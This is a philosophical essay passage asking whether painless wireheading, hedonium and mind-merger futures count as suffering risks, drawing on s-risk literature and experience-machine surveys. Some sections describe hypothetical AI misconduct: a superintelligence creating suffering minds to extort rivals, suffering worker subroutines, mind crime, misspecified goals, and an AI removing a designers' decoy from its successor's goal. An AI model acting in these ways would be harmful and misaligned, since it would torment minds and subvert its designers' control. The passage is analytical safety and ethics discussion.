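But an animal might die in ten minutes, while a mind around the star could suffer for a million years. Ten trillion minds suffering for that long would experience as much agony as a million billion ten-minute deaths every year for 500 million years. Whether animals in nature have suffered more than that probably depends on whether very small creatures, such as insects and newly hatched fish, can suffer.

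A larger civilization would make these doubts less important. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. If ten million galaxies each had only a billion inhabited stars, the same rate of one in a trillion would give 10^29 minds in agony.

The newer definition gives a different answer for the single star. Expected future suffering is an average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Rozas reports that Baumann puts the probability of an s-risk at 0.001 or more. If the future with 10^29 sufferers has a probability of 0.001, it alone adds 10^26 sufferers to the expected total, and the ten trillion around our star are a ten-trillionth of that. A future could therefore contain many times the suffering of all human history and still be negligible by the newer definition.

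If everyone in a future of chosen bliss stays on Earth, with a population of ten billion, a rate of one in a trillion would most likely mean that nobody suffered. But a higher rate could do great harm if it lasted long enough. If one person in a thousand were in agony at any time for a billion years, there would be 10^16 years of agony, about 1,700 times as much as if every human ever born had spent fifty years in agony.

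Even so, this future doesn't fit any of Sotala and Gloor's three types, because it has only ten million sufferers at any given time and the happy always outnumber them. In a footnote, Sotala and Gloor mention a possible fourth type, a pan-generational version of the astronomical outcome, but leave it out to keep the list short. That type may matter most for a wireheading future that is supposed to last for ages.

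### A violent beginning

These futures could involve suffering in several ways, most obviously during the transition, when people who didn't want to merge might have to be defeated.

A forced merger limited to Earth would be horrific, but it would not be an s-risk. If ten billion people spent a month in agony, they would suffer for a little over 800 million years in total. Past human suffering would match that total if everyone who has ever lived had suffered severely for only about three days. The suffering from a forced merger could reach an astronomical scale if the population had already spread across many stars, or if its minds ran on computers that could speed up their experience of time.

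Daniel retells a story from the television series *Black Mirror* that shows how this might work. Greta, a human mind uploaded to a small device, refuses to run her owner's smart home. The operator speeds up time for her so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He only wants her to comply and doesn't enjoy hurting her. Daniel points out that the story isn't an s-risk, since it involves only one victim. But if someone did this to trillions of uploaded minds until they agreed to merge, it could be one, even though the merger would look voluntary.

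Neither Daniel nor Sotala and Gloor discuss forced mergers, but both sources discuss suffering that results from conflict. Sotala and Gloor consider a superintelligence that creates suffering minds to extort a rival that cares about them. A machine that aimed to maximize pleasure and minimize pain would be an ideal target for such threats, which would have no effect on a machine that aimed only to make paperclips.

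Sotala and Gloor describe an optimistic argument by Shulman. Future civilizations might devote some resources to matter optimized for pleasure (hedonium) or for suffering, and if both were equally easy to produce, even a weak preference for kindness would ensure more pleasure than suffering in total. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes net suffering less likely, but they point out that the possibility of optimized suffering, including its use for extortion, makes astronomical suffering more likely. A universe could contain a great deal of hedonium and a smaller but still astronomical amount of matter optimized for suffering.

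### Minds outside the bliss

The stipulation that everyone is happy depends on who counts as "everyone". Sotala and Gloor warn that a superintelligence might be programmed to care only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like ours, and might ignore the suffering of the rest. Such a machine could give every human permanent bliss and conclude, by its own standards, that no one was in pain, even if other minds were suffering.

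Animals are the most likely to be left out of a future without pain. DiGiovanni discusses how settlers might spread wildlife to other planets and do nothing about predation and disease, perhaps because they value undisturbed nature. On average, each planet would then repeat something like the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. Even people who planned to withdraw into a life of bliss might spread wildlife first, because they thought it generous to leave behind a galaxy full of life.

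There may also be suffering creatures elsewhere already. DiGiovanni calls suffering that occurs without any agent's intervention a "natural" s-risk, and cites an estimate that the Milky Way may have billions of planets capable of supporting life. An advanced civilization might one day be able to help any creatures living there. If it entered uniform bliss instead, the bliss wouldn't cause their suffering in the way that a factory farm does, but it would leave the people most able to end it with no motive to do so. This objection to wireheading doesn't require any view about what pleasure is worth.

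### Workers who feel

The Center for Reducing Suffering calls an s-risk "incidental" when an efficient way to reach a goal causes a lot of suffering that nobody is trying to cause. Those responsible may not care, or they may prefer a painless method but be unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires. Blissful futures seem especially prone to this risk because their inhabitants do no work, so something else must do all of it.

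Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence might build worker robots or programs that feel pain if this was the most efficient way to control them. They call such minds "suffering subroutines". Pain seems to have evolved to guide behaviour, which is some evidence that it is a simple way to do so. If beings in uniform bliss rely on machines that feel pain to guide them, the pain has moved to the machines rather than disappeared.

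These workers might have very little happiness to make up for it. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory in which negative emotions produce specific responses, such as escaping danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration that build skills, friendships and other resources. A superintelligence that wanted obedient workers would have plenty of use for the specific responses, but it might have no use for the workers' friendships.

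Hedonium replacement could also involve suffering, because the machine that builds the hedonium may have a reason to accept it. Sotala and Gloor consider a superintelligence with roughly the goals of a classical utilitarian. They cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonizing space means losing 10^14 potential lives. If painless robots took longer to design than suffering ones, the machine might use the suffering ones rather than wait.

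A day has 86,400 seconds, so a delay of one day would prevent about 8.6 × 10^18 happy lives. If one miserable life cancels out one happy life, the machine's goal would justify creating almost that many miserable workers to save a day, which is more than 70 million for every human ever born. The machine wouldn't be malfunctioning. The galaxies might be full of pleasure afterwards, but the suffering during the work would still have been astronomical.

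There are also reasons to expect less suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe an argument by West that people are generally lazy, not evil. On this view, they use factory farming because it is the cheapest way to make meat, and would give it up if growing meat from cells became cheaper. DiGiovanni says that if it is very easy to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all, an s-risk from this source is unlikely by default. A civilization that could make hedonium would presumably know more about designing happy minds than any before it, so it could probably make its workers reasonably happy.

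Whether anyone would make sure the machines don't suffer depends on who is in charge. If people plan their own retirement into bliss and care about their machines, they can insist on workers that are happy or feel nothing. If a machine is told only to keep humans happy, nobody may ever check. Checking would also be hard, because nobody knows which processes can suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that if very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent superintelligence would be likely to create them in large numbers by accident. Such accidents would be rarer if suffering requires something special, such as a particular kind of self-model.

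The definition of net suffering gives an odd result for merger futures. Suppose the single merged mind is perfectly contented, but the two robots that maintain it are miserable. This counts as net suffering because two unhappy lives outnumber one happy life. Around our imaginary star, more than 5 × 10^24 minds would have to be miserable for the same result. Counting lives works tolerably well for populations of separate people, but it makes little sense to give a mind formed from billions of people the same weight as a single robot.

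### Simulated sufferers

A blissful civilization might also contain suffering inside its computers. Sotala and Gloor discuss "mind crime", Bostrom's term for the harm an AI would do if it simulated people in enough detail to make them conscious and mistreated or deleted them. The AI might run such simulations to study psychology, or to work out how often intelligent life evolves elsewhere. The second might require simulating the evolution of animals, including their suffering.

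People in permanent bliss can't defend themselves, so their guardian would need to do research to predict threats, and aliens would be an obvious one to study. DiGiovanni imagines civilizations that simulate the evolution of other intelligent species to avoid harmful encounters with them. If the guardian did the same, many generations of simulated creatures might suffer, and it might leave the suffering in to keep the simulation accurate or to save effort. The more it was willing to do to protect the bliss, the more of these simulations it would have reason to run.

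### Bliss that goes wrong

In all these cases, the bliss is real and the suffering occurs elsewhere. It is also possible that the supposed bliss is not pleasant at all.

DiGiovanni describes "near misses", in which a machine almost acquires the right goal. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so a machine whose goal is completely unlike human values will probably not try to create any. But a machine whose goal involves conscious minds and is based on a mistaken idea of happiness could deliberately create as many suffering minds as possible. OpenAI had a harmless version of this problem when a bug caused a language model to maximize the kind of outputs it was supposed to learn to avoid, those that people rated poorly.

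Hedonium seems particularly vulnerable to a near miss, because it depends entirely on getting one thing right. If a machine maximized wanting instead of liking, it might fill the universe with minds that craved something intensely and never enjoyed it. Sotala and Gloor describe a view found in Epicureanism and Buddhism that craving pleasure is a form of suffering. If the craving was severe, nearly every mind would be suffering while the machine recorded complete success. That would be a net suffering outcome, and a pan-generational one if it was permanent.

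Sotala and Gloor discuss errors of this kind under the heading "flawed realization". This can cause confusion because Bostrom's class of the same name doesn't require any suffering. A painless wireheading future could be a flawed realization in Bostrom's sense without being one of the suffering risks that Sotala and Gloor discuss under that heading.

### Both kinds of catastrophe, one, or neither

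People sometimes treat s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, and Daniel introduces them that way. But he allows an exception for a universe with one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Anyone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say that humanity had reached its full potential there, and that the s-risk had occurred without an existential catastrophe. A table in Baumann's FAQ gives an example of each combination of existential risk and s-risk. An uncontrolled AI is both. An empty universe is only an existential risk, and suffering subroutines that are useful to a flourishing civilization are only an s-risk. A utopian future is neither.

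Blissful futures can also fall into all four groups.

| | Most of humanity's potential is lost | Most of it is realized |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | Hedonium with suffering workers, judged by someone who wants more than pleasure | The same hedonium, judged by a hedonist who thinks the pleasure outweighs the pain |
| No astronomical suffering | Chosen bliss, confined to Earth | Painless hedonium across many galaxies, judged by a hedonist |

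The two descriptions of hedonium with suffering workers are in different columns, even though they describe the same future, because the column depends on the judge's values. The row depends mainly on how much suffering there is, which may be very hard to find out but doesn't change when someone adopts a different view of friendship or art.

People also disagree about how much happiness it takes to outweigh agony, or whether any amount can. Sotala and Gloor mention Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child. Some citizens accept this, and others leave. The star with one sufferer in a trillion has ten trillion people in the child's position, but also far more happy citizens for each of them.

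Those who would leave Omelas may prefer the second of two views that Baumann describes, on which what counts as humanity's potential depends on one's values. Someone might think that a cosmic future is valuable only if it contains no severe suffering. For that person, every s-risk is an existential risk by definition, so the upper right cell of the table is empty. Chosen bliss stays in the bottom row because it contains no suffering, whatever the standard for humanity's potential.

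## Are there good reasons to call a painless future a suffering risk anyway?

Someone who calls a painless wireheading future a suffering risk may be confusing the loss of good things with the presence of terrible ones. The argument behind this charge has three steps:

1. An s-risk must involve suffering, which is one kind of disvalue.
2. What is wrong with painless wireheading and merger futures is that they lack things of value, such as friendship, discovery or other people.
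3. A loss of value, however large, does not add up to any suffering.

It follows that these futures are not s-risks, however disappointing they may be.

A loss can grow without anyone suffering. Suppose astronomers discovered that a civilization could reach ten times as many galaxies as anyone had thought. The best possible future would become about ten times as good, so a blissful future confined to Earth would fall short of it by about ten times as much, even though nobody living in that future would feel any different.

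The claim that these futures merely lack good things is easier to doubt. A future without pain might still contain something else that is bad in itself, such as an injustice that never ends. Its critics would then be objecting to a real harm rather than mistaking a loss for one, but they would still need a further argument that the harm was suffering.

### How people use the term

Clear examples of the mistake are hard to find. One blog post on s-risks includes an AI that stimulates everyone's pleasure centres to raise the average score on happiness surveys. But two commenters on forums about AI distinguish such futures from s-risks. One separates AIs that make people happy by strange means from AIs that try to make people happy and fail, and associates only the failures with s-risks. The other would rather see humanity go extinct than drugged all the time, but doesn't call the drugged future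 an s-risk.

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), also has separate entries for suffering risks and for futures in which people are safe and comfortable but "existentially adrift".

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses a looser definition. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he describes s-risks as outcomes in which "everyone wishes they were dead". Fridman asks him about a future in which humans are like squirrels that someone feeds dopamine and keeps busy with fun activities. Neither of them calls this future an s-risk, though it would be an obvious moment to do so. When Fridman later asks for an example of an s-risk, Yampolskiy imagines someone who cures ageing to torture people for as long as possible.

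The wider usage therefore looks more like a possible reading of the term than a common error. Some reasons might still lead a careful person to adopt it.

### Fates worse than death

Some people online explain "s-risk" as a fate worse than extinction. By that definition, permanent wireheading is an s-risk if it is worse than extinction, whether or not it hurts.

Painless wireheading clearly isn't a suffering risk by Yampolskiy's version of the test, because wireheads don't wish they were dead. The argument works only if outsiders decide which fates are worse than death, and outsiders can object to almost anything. A devout person might think a galaxy full of happy atheists was worse than an empty one. Calling that galaxy a suffering risk would be strange, and the label wouldn't help anyone decide what to prevent.

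This explanation of the term would also exclude some real s-risks, since many people would choose a cosmos where one being in a trillion suffers and the rest are blissful over extinction.

### Bliss by force

Suppose someone drugs all ten billion people on Earth into permanent bliss against their will. Nobody suffers, but they all remain captives. If this lasts for a billion years and each year of captivity counts as a further wrong, the total is 10^19 person-years of violated autonomy. People who take rights seriously could reasonably say that the value of such a future is far below zero.

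If imposing bliss on people violates their rights, a painless future could contain disvalue without containing suffering. A landlord who secretly films a tenant for years wrongs her even if she never finds out, but we wouldn't say that she suffered. Sotala and Gloor suggest that rights-based theories could object to s-risks partly because a mind in enormous suffering may have no meaningful way to escape, which would violate its right to autonomy. In their example the violation occurs alongside suffering, but imposed bliss involves only the violation.

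It is less clear whether consent removes the problem. Courts would not enforce a contract in which a man sold himself into slavery, even if he signed it freely. One might similarly argue that nobody can validly give up all their future choices, and therefore that even chosen bliss violates people's autonomy for as long as it lasts. But a large part of the reason not to enforce the slavery contract is that the man may one day want to leave, and someone in permanent bliss will never want to.

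The wrongs at the start of the forced merger might be as bad as ten billion murders. But if the merger ends the separate people, nobody would remain captive, so years of captivity wouldn't add up.

### Wishes that nobody remembers

Suppose a woman asks a friend to burn her letters after her death, and he publishes them instead. Many people would say he has harmed her, even though she can't feel anything. If frustrating someone's wishes harms them even when they never notice, then a forced merger harms everyone who wanted to stay separate or to watch their children grow up, no matter how content the merged mind is.

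This view gives less reason to condemn painless futures than one might expect, however. Sotala and Gloor mention "antifrustrationism", which they attribute to the philosopher Fehige. They explain that, on his view, adding a new life to the world is at best neutral, and only if the life contains no suffering and no frustrated preferences. Lives of uniform bliss meet this condition because nobody living them wants anything they don't have, whereas ordinary happy lives contain plenty of suffering and frustration. So an antifrustrationist who had to choose which lives to create should prefer hedonium to a universe of flourishing people.

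The remaining possible reason is that a painless future could go against the wishes of people who lived before it. When people choose bliss or a merger, they get what they want, at least by their latest wishes, but some of the dead hoped their descendants would keep up the family farm or religion. Every generation disappoints its ancestors in this way, and few people consider that a catastrophe. Permanent bliss might be different because it would disappoint nearly all past generations at once, including everyone who worked on something they expected others to finish, but the dead still wouldn't suffer.

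### Degradation

A further objection is that permanent bliss would degrade people. Fridman seems to have this in mind when he says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that in the dopamine-fed future "the fire of human consciousness is dimmed".

Most people would call a physicist degraded if she were given the mind of a contented dog, though they wouldn't say the same of the dog. Degradation seems to be a fall from what someone used to be. It could therefore apply to the first people who chose a life of bliss, but not to hedonium or to minds designed for bliss from the start. One could reply that humanity as a whole has fallen even if no individual has, but that is a complaint about how history turned out, not about how any life is going.

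It is also unclear whether degradation is bad in itself or just a very large loss. One test is whether the physicist would be better off dead. Someone who thinks he would be is judging the life itself to be bad, while someone who thinks his life is still worth something, though much less than before, is objecting to a loss. Neither view implies that he is suffering.

The argument also depends on our being able to tell which changes are for the worse, and this is disputed for mergers. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020, in *Neuroethics*) argues that people are wrong to see the joining of human minds as a nightmare, and that a hivemind society could be desirable and allow a form of "sentient flourishing". If that is right, a merger might be more like growing up than like brain damage.

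### If the bliss wore off

One argument for the wider usage does involve suffering. In Ikigai Podcast's *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche*, the host, Nicholas Kemp, suggests that people who were happy forever might get sick of it, so that happiness itself became a source of suffering. If he is right, permanent bliss on a large enough scale could be an s-risk. But it would no longer be painless, so he is questioning whether permanent bliss can be painless. Pearce's point that boredom has a neurochemical basis gives some reason to think it can.

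People who care most about preventing suffering have especially little reason to adopt the wider usage. On the Epicurean and Buddhist view that Sotala and Gloor describe, pleasure is good only because it takes our minds off suffering, so a tranquil state with nothing bothersome in it is already perfect for the person experiencing it, even without intense pleasure. Chosen bliss would then lack nothing that mattered. Anyone who held this view and called chosen bliss a suffering risk would be classing one of the best possible futures with a galaxy full of torture.

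### Worse than paperclips

The arguments about rights, wishes and degradation could each support the claim that a painless future is below zero. Anyone they persuade needs a word for terrible futures that doesn't refer to suffering. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses "hyperexistential risk" for an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, which stand for anything worthless. His example is a scenario like Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer keeps the last humans alive to torment them. But the definition requires only that the outcome be worse than the paperclip one, so a painless future could qualify.

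For Yudkowsky, a future is hyperexistential only if it is worse than one in which everyone alive is killed and the universe is turned into paperclips. This test is harder to meet than being below the zero point, which is an empty universe that might never have had anyone in it.

| Case | How it differs from the baseline | It is worse only if |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen bliss | Nobody kills anyone, and people get what they chose | Living in bliss is worse than being killed |
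| Hedonium replacement | Pleasure takes the place of paperclips | Pleasure without persons is bad in itself |
| Willing merger | Everyone consents, and one contented mind exists | That mind's existence is worse than the killing of everyone |
| Forced merger | Fusion takes the place of killing, and one contented mind exists | Forced fusion is a worse wrong than killing, or the mind's existence is bad in itself |

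Quick hedonium replacement seems the least likely to pass, since it is almost the same as the baseline. People might find a universe of disembodied pleasure grotesque, but a universe of paperclips is also grotesque, and hedonium may at least feel pleasure. The willing merger is also very unlikely to pass. Chosen bliss passes only for someone who sincerely believes that being drugged is worse for people than being dead.

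Imposed bliss is more likely to count as hyperexistential than any of the four test cases. If a woman would rather be shot than spend eternity drugged against her will, then that eternity is worse than death by her own standards. If almost everyone felt the same way, the case for calling imposed bliss hyperexistential would be fairly strong. Someone who judged by how she felt once she was drugged would disagree. The forced merger could also count, for similar reasons, if people dreaded losing themselves in another mind more than dying.

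Yudkowsky introduced the term to make a point about AI design that applies differently to bliss. Like DiGiovanni, he thinks very few possible goals would make an AI aim for the worst outcomes, so it is feasible to stay well away from those goals.

An AI that explicitly represents everything humans value is one error away from pursuing the opposite. If V is a formula for how good an outcome is, then −V is a formula for how bad it is, so an error that reversed the sign would make the AI pursue the worst outcome it can find. Likewise, a machine built to maximize pleasure minus pain would make hedonium if everything went well, but dolorium if the sign flipped. Someone who thinks hedonium would be wonderful could therefore still regard a machine built to make it as a hyperexistential risk.

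He considers protecting the AI with a decoy. Its designers could tell it that the worst possible event is for a certain meaningless code to appear on a piece of paper. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with such pieces of paper, which would be no worse than covering it with paperclips. But he thinks this would fail. The AI would realize that the event was likely only because its own goal mentioned it, and would then have a reason to leave the decoy out when it designed its successor.

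For early AI systems, Yudkowsky prefers not to represent human values completely, especially the parts about what is worse than death. If people had to label examples of bad outcomes for an AI, they could give death and anything worse the same label. Outcomes that were bad but better than death could have another label, for things the AI should notice and describe to its operators. Painless wireheading would probably get this second label. Lumping different catastrophes together in this way might make people safer, because a machine that can't distinguish torture from death can't deliberately choose torture, but the people deciding what to prevent still need to know the difference.

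### Names for the loss

Another term, "value extinction", describes a loss that needn't involve pain. Sotala and Gloor, who credit the idea to Yudkowsky, use it for a future in which some form of humanity may survive but an AI controls everything according to values that all present-day people would consider worthless. The term would fit a future in which an AI kept our descendants counting grains of sand forever.

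The term "value extinction" suits blissful futures less well, because of the word "all" in its definition. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that some effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can, regard wireheading and hedonium as highly positive. As long as there are a few such people, a future run for the sake of pleasure isn't a value extinction. The term also requires an AI to be in control, so it doesn't cover people who choose bliss and run it themselves. Nor does it help someone who thinks permanent bliss has some value, but only a twentieth of what humanity could have had.

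"Ikigai risk", or "i-risk", comes closer to describing what disturbs people about chosen bliss. *Ikigai* is a Japanese word for a reason or purpose to live. Ziesche and Yampolskiy coined the term "i-risk" in *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI* for undesirable scenarios in which humans, and potentially other minds, can't pursue their own ikigai. Ziesche told the Ikigai Podcast that even if we survive and don't suffer, "there's still something missing". Painless futures are hard to classify for the same reason, since they may lack something important without involving extinction or suffering.

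But the people he and Yampolskiy have in mind are mostly not wireheads. Yampolskiy's examples on the Lex Fridman Podcast are artists, writers and scientists whose work can no longer compete with machines'. They would know what they had lost, and many would be unhappy about it. In *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest suicide, drug addiction and extreme social withdrawal as possible indicators of the problem. Of these, a civilization that had chosen bliss might show only the addiction.

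The same paper distinguishes *ikigai kan*, the feeling that life is satisfying and worth living, from *ikigai taishō*, the activities and experiences that give rise to it. Direct stimulation could in principle supply the feeling without the activities. Since the definition of i-risk refers to pursuing one's ikigai, it seems to require the activities, so chosen bliss would count as an i-risk even if everyone in it felt that life was full of purpose. One could object that people who choose bliss give up their ikigai freely rather than being deprived of it.

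This loss would be hard to detect by asking people about it. The ikigai-9 questionnaire, which Ziesche and Yampolskiy discuss, consists of nine statements. A wirehead could sincerely agree with "I often feel that I'm happy", and the right stimulation might also make him believe, falsely, that somebody needed him. In uniform bliss he presumably wouldn't agree that he would like to learn something new, but a designer who wanted a perfect score would only have to add a pleasant feeling of curiosity.

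The term is little help in classifying merger futures, because a merged mind could have many projects and so plenty of ikigai, though nobody to share it with. The term is also hard to apply to hedonium, because it is unclear whether a mind can be deprived of a purpose it was never able to have. The category also has no minimum size or duration. Ziesche and Yampolskiy are most concerned about large numbers of people, but they don't require the loss to be permanent, so the category could include both a generation of illustrators who lose their jobs and a billion years of bliss.

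Their proposed remedy for i-risk could resemble wireheading. They want AI to create virtual worlds that give people something worth doing. Doctors could treat simulated patients, students could learn languages invented by an AI, and anyone could look after a pet they found cuter than any they had seen before. The AI would measure how people responded, adjust the activities to strengthen their sense of purpose, and praise their performance. Yampolskiy has separately proposed giving each person a private virtual universe, which others could visit by invitation.

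He warns that people who tamper with their own reward channel could end up "blissing out a little too much". But an AI that keeps adjusting a world until its one inhabitant feels as fulfilled as possible is also acting on that person's rewards, though less directly than an electrode would. Ziesche and Yampolskiy distinguish purposeful activity from passive entertainment, which they say can be addictive. They also say that if the characters in these worlds could feel, nobody should harm them. That would be a problem for the doctor, whose sense of purpose depends on her patients being ill.

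## Which theories of value count a blissful future as a success?

People may disagree about a blissful future because they disagree about what makes a life good, or about whether it is good to create new lives at all. Someone could believe that pleasure is all that matters in a life and still see no reason to fill galaxies with beings that feel it. Chosen bliss mainly raises the first question, since it adds nobody to the population, but hedonium raises both.

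### Hedonists and the best use of a galaxy

As Crisp explains in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, hedonists think pleasure is good only because it is pleasant, so it doesn't matter whether it comes from a friend or an electrode. Classical utilitarians add that the best world is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, whoever feels it. For them, hedonium is more or less by definition close to the best possible use of resources.

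Ordinary human life compares poorly with hedonium. If hedonium yielded a thousand times as much pleasure as a happy town from the same energy, a universe of happy towns would realize only 0.1% of the available value. It would be a flawed realization in Bostrom's sense, even though everyone living in it would think it had gone very well.

The distinction between loss of value and disvalue also matters less to classical utilitarians than to almost anyone else. Sotala and Gloor point out that classical utilitarianism is symmetrical, so 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. Failing to create the happy lives is therefore as large a mistake as creating the miserable ones.

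Even so, a hedonistic utilitarian gains very little by killing and replacing humanity. Ten million galaxies with a billion stars each contain 10^16 stars, so leaving people alone around one star and converting the rest to hedonium would reduce the total by one part in 10^16. A strict utilitarian would still convert the last star, a conclusion that puts people off the theory.

By the same standard, chosen bliss on Earth is better than the present and far better than an empty universe, but it wastes all the other stars. Choosing it may also neglect a duty to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that a hedonistic utilitarian shouldn't retire into a pleasure machine while others remain outside, because she could do more good by staying out and persuading two of them to go in. She may also have obligations to future generations. Consistent utilitarians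 would therefore postpone their own bliss until they had put the other galaxies to use.

A hedonist also has a reason to avoid any irreversible choice, because nobody knows what the best pleasure is. *Wireheading Done Right* distinguishes the "fast" euphoria of stimulants and anticipation, the "slow" euphoria of opioids and hugs, and a "spiritual" kind that depends on how someone sees the big picture. It predicts that a whole generation will get lost in just one of these, and proposes combining bliss with a systematic exploration of states of consciousness. If people locked in the first bliss they perfected, and an undiscovered one was ten times as good, they would lose 90% of the pleasure they could have had.

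### Why anyone believes it

Some hedonists think we can observe that pleasure is good. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, a guest essay on Utilitarianism.net, argues that we are directly acquainted with the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain whenever we feel them. If so, hedonium would be full of something whose value we know firsthand, whereas our evidence for the value of knowledge or achievement is less direct. Critics can accept that we observe the goodness of pleasure and still reject hedonism, because observing that one thing is good doesn't show that nothing else is.

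Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* starts from the "experience requirement", the idea that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experience feels. Critics of chosen bliss usually say that wireheads are missing friendship. A hedonist can reply that friendship would benefit wireheads only if it changed how they felt, and that they could hardly feel better than they already do. To resist this, critics have to say that a life can go badly in ways the person living it never feels, as people say of a husband whose wife secretly despises him.

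Bramble admits that hedonism has relatively few advocates today, and attributes this mainly to three objections. One of them, the old "philosophy of swine" objection, is that hedonists value a pig's contentment as highly as a person's. It has some force against uniform bliss, which a fairly simple mind could enjoy. A hedonist could answer that repeating the same pleasure adds nothing to a life. But then a billion years of uniform bliss would be worth no more than the first few minutes, and chosen bliss would be one of the worst uses of resources by a hedonist's own standards.

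In remarks on HedWeb, Pearce replies to people who think a life without hardship would have no meaning. He calls pain and suffering "nihilistic" and says prolonged suffering drains life of meaning and purpose. He has a point about psychology, since people in deep depression often find everything pointless and people in love rarely do. His critics would reply that feeling that your life has a purpose is different from having one.

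### Would people plug in?

The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine. In it, neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you think you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. In *The Experience Machine*, he explains that we want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in the tank is "an indeterminate blob", neither kind nor courageous.

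Many philosophers took this as a refutation of hedonism, and the philosopher Dan Weijers found twenty-eight who had said so. Around 2010, a few researchers began asking people what they would do.

When Weijers gave Nozick's scenario to 79 people, only 16% said they would plug in. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused seemed to reject one of the scenario's stipulations, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

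De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man explains that there has been a mix-up and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. There were three versions of the story, with 24 students for each.

| What students heard about their real life | Share who chose reality |
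|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. On this explanation, people refuse Nozick's machine because they are used to the life they have, whether or not it is real. De Brigard's later chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) discusses risk aversion as another possible influence.

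The experiment was small, so the gap between the first and last versions is a single student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only the 13% from the prison version, which makes the effect look larger than it was, since that version mostly shows that people don't want to go to prison. When students heard nothing about their real life, 46% stayed in the machine. If habit alone explained this, the figure should have been closer to the 84% who refuse to enter one.

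Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias in both directions. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Participants were asked which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and everyone else. Of 82 people, 54.5% chose the machine.

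The difference from Nozick's version is about 40 percentage points. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) attributes 16 of those points to reducing irrelevant factors in the scenario, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Weijers concluded in the earlier paper that the Boris case isn't strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

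Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Boris would be much happier in the machine. People might choose it for him even if they value reality, because they value pleasure more. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 paid online participants on Mechanical Turk. This time 73 chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

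Respondents couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 explained their choice that way. A more serious problem is that Boris would lose no pleasure by choosing reality. Anyone with any doubt about hedonism should choose reality when the pleasure is equal, in case it matters. The result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

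Philosophers' answers don't seem much more reliable than anyone else's. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* presents evidence against the claim that their training protects them from these biases. The philosophers Löhr tested were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the machine.

### From one life to a whole future

In 2018 Weijers reported two further surveys that are more relevant to chosen bliss. Of 140 people in the United States, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in a machine where they would meet only simulated people. The share was 68% among the 101 people who read a version in which their family and friends had all gone into separate machines and would never be in contact again.

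Weijers suggests that much of what people value about reality is the people they know there. In chosen bliss, everyone else enters too, so the 68% may be the better guide. The result also suggests how a society might arrive at chosen bliss. Each person who enters makes reality lonelier for those who remain, so people who would have refused at the start might agree near the end. Everyone could end up choosing bliss even if most would have preferred that nobody did.

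But the machine in these surveys offers a much richer life than chosen bliss. Its users experience falling in love, facing difficult situations and sometimes grieving, whereas someone in uniform bliss doesn't even have the experience of doing anything. Hindriks and Douven asked about something closer to wireheading in this respect, a pill that gives people pleasant feelings without altering what they perceive. The share in favour was 53%, compared with 29% for the machine. However, people who take the pill can presumably keep their jobs and friends.

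Inglis (2021) argues in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* that Nozick's machine is a poor test of hedonism because its users might still pursue truth or beauty. Inglis's alternative gives everyone pure pleasure and nothing else, so it is almost the same as chosen bliss. Only about 5% of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve.

This is the most direct evidence of what people think about a wireheading future, and they overwhelmingly dislike it. But status quo bias could affect these answers at least as much as it affects answers to Nozick's question, since the proposal would abolish everything people are used to. A fairer test would be to tell people that humanity has been in bliss for a million years and ask them whether to wake everyone up.

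The surveys also can't settle what is valuable. Most people value wealth, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. According to the encyclopedia, Nozick's argument works best as an inference to the best explanation: so many people care about reality for its own sake that reality probably has value. This inference is weaker for whole futures, because people's inability to imagine a billion years of anything can explain their reactions just as easily.

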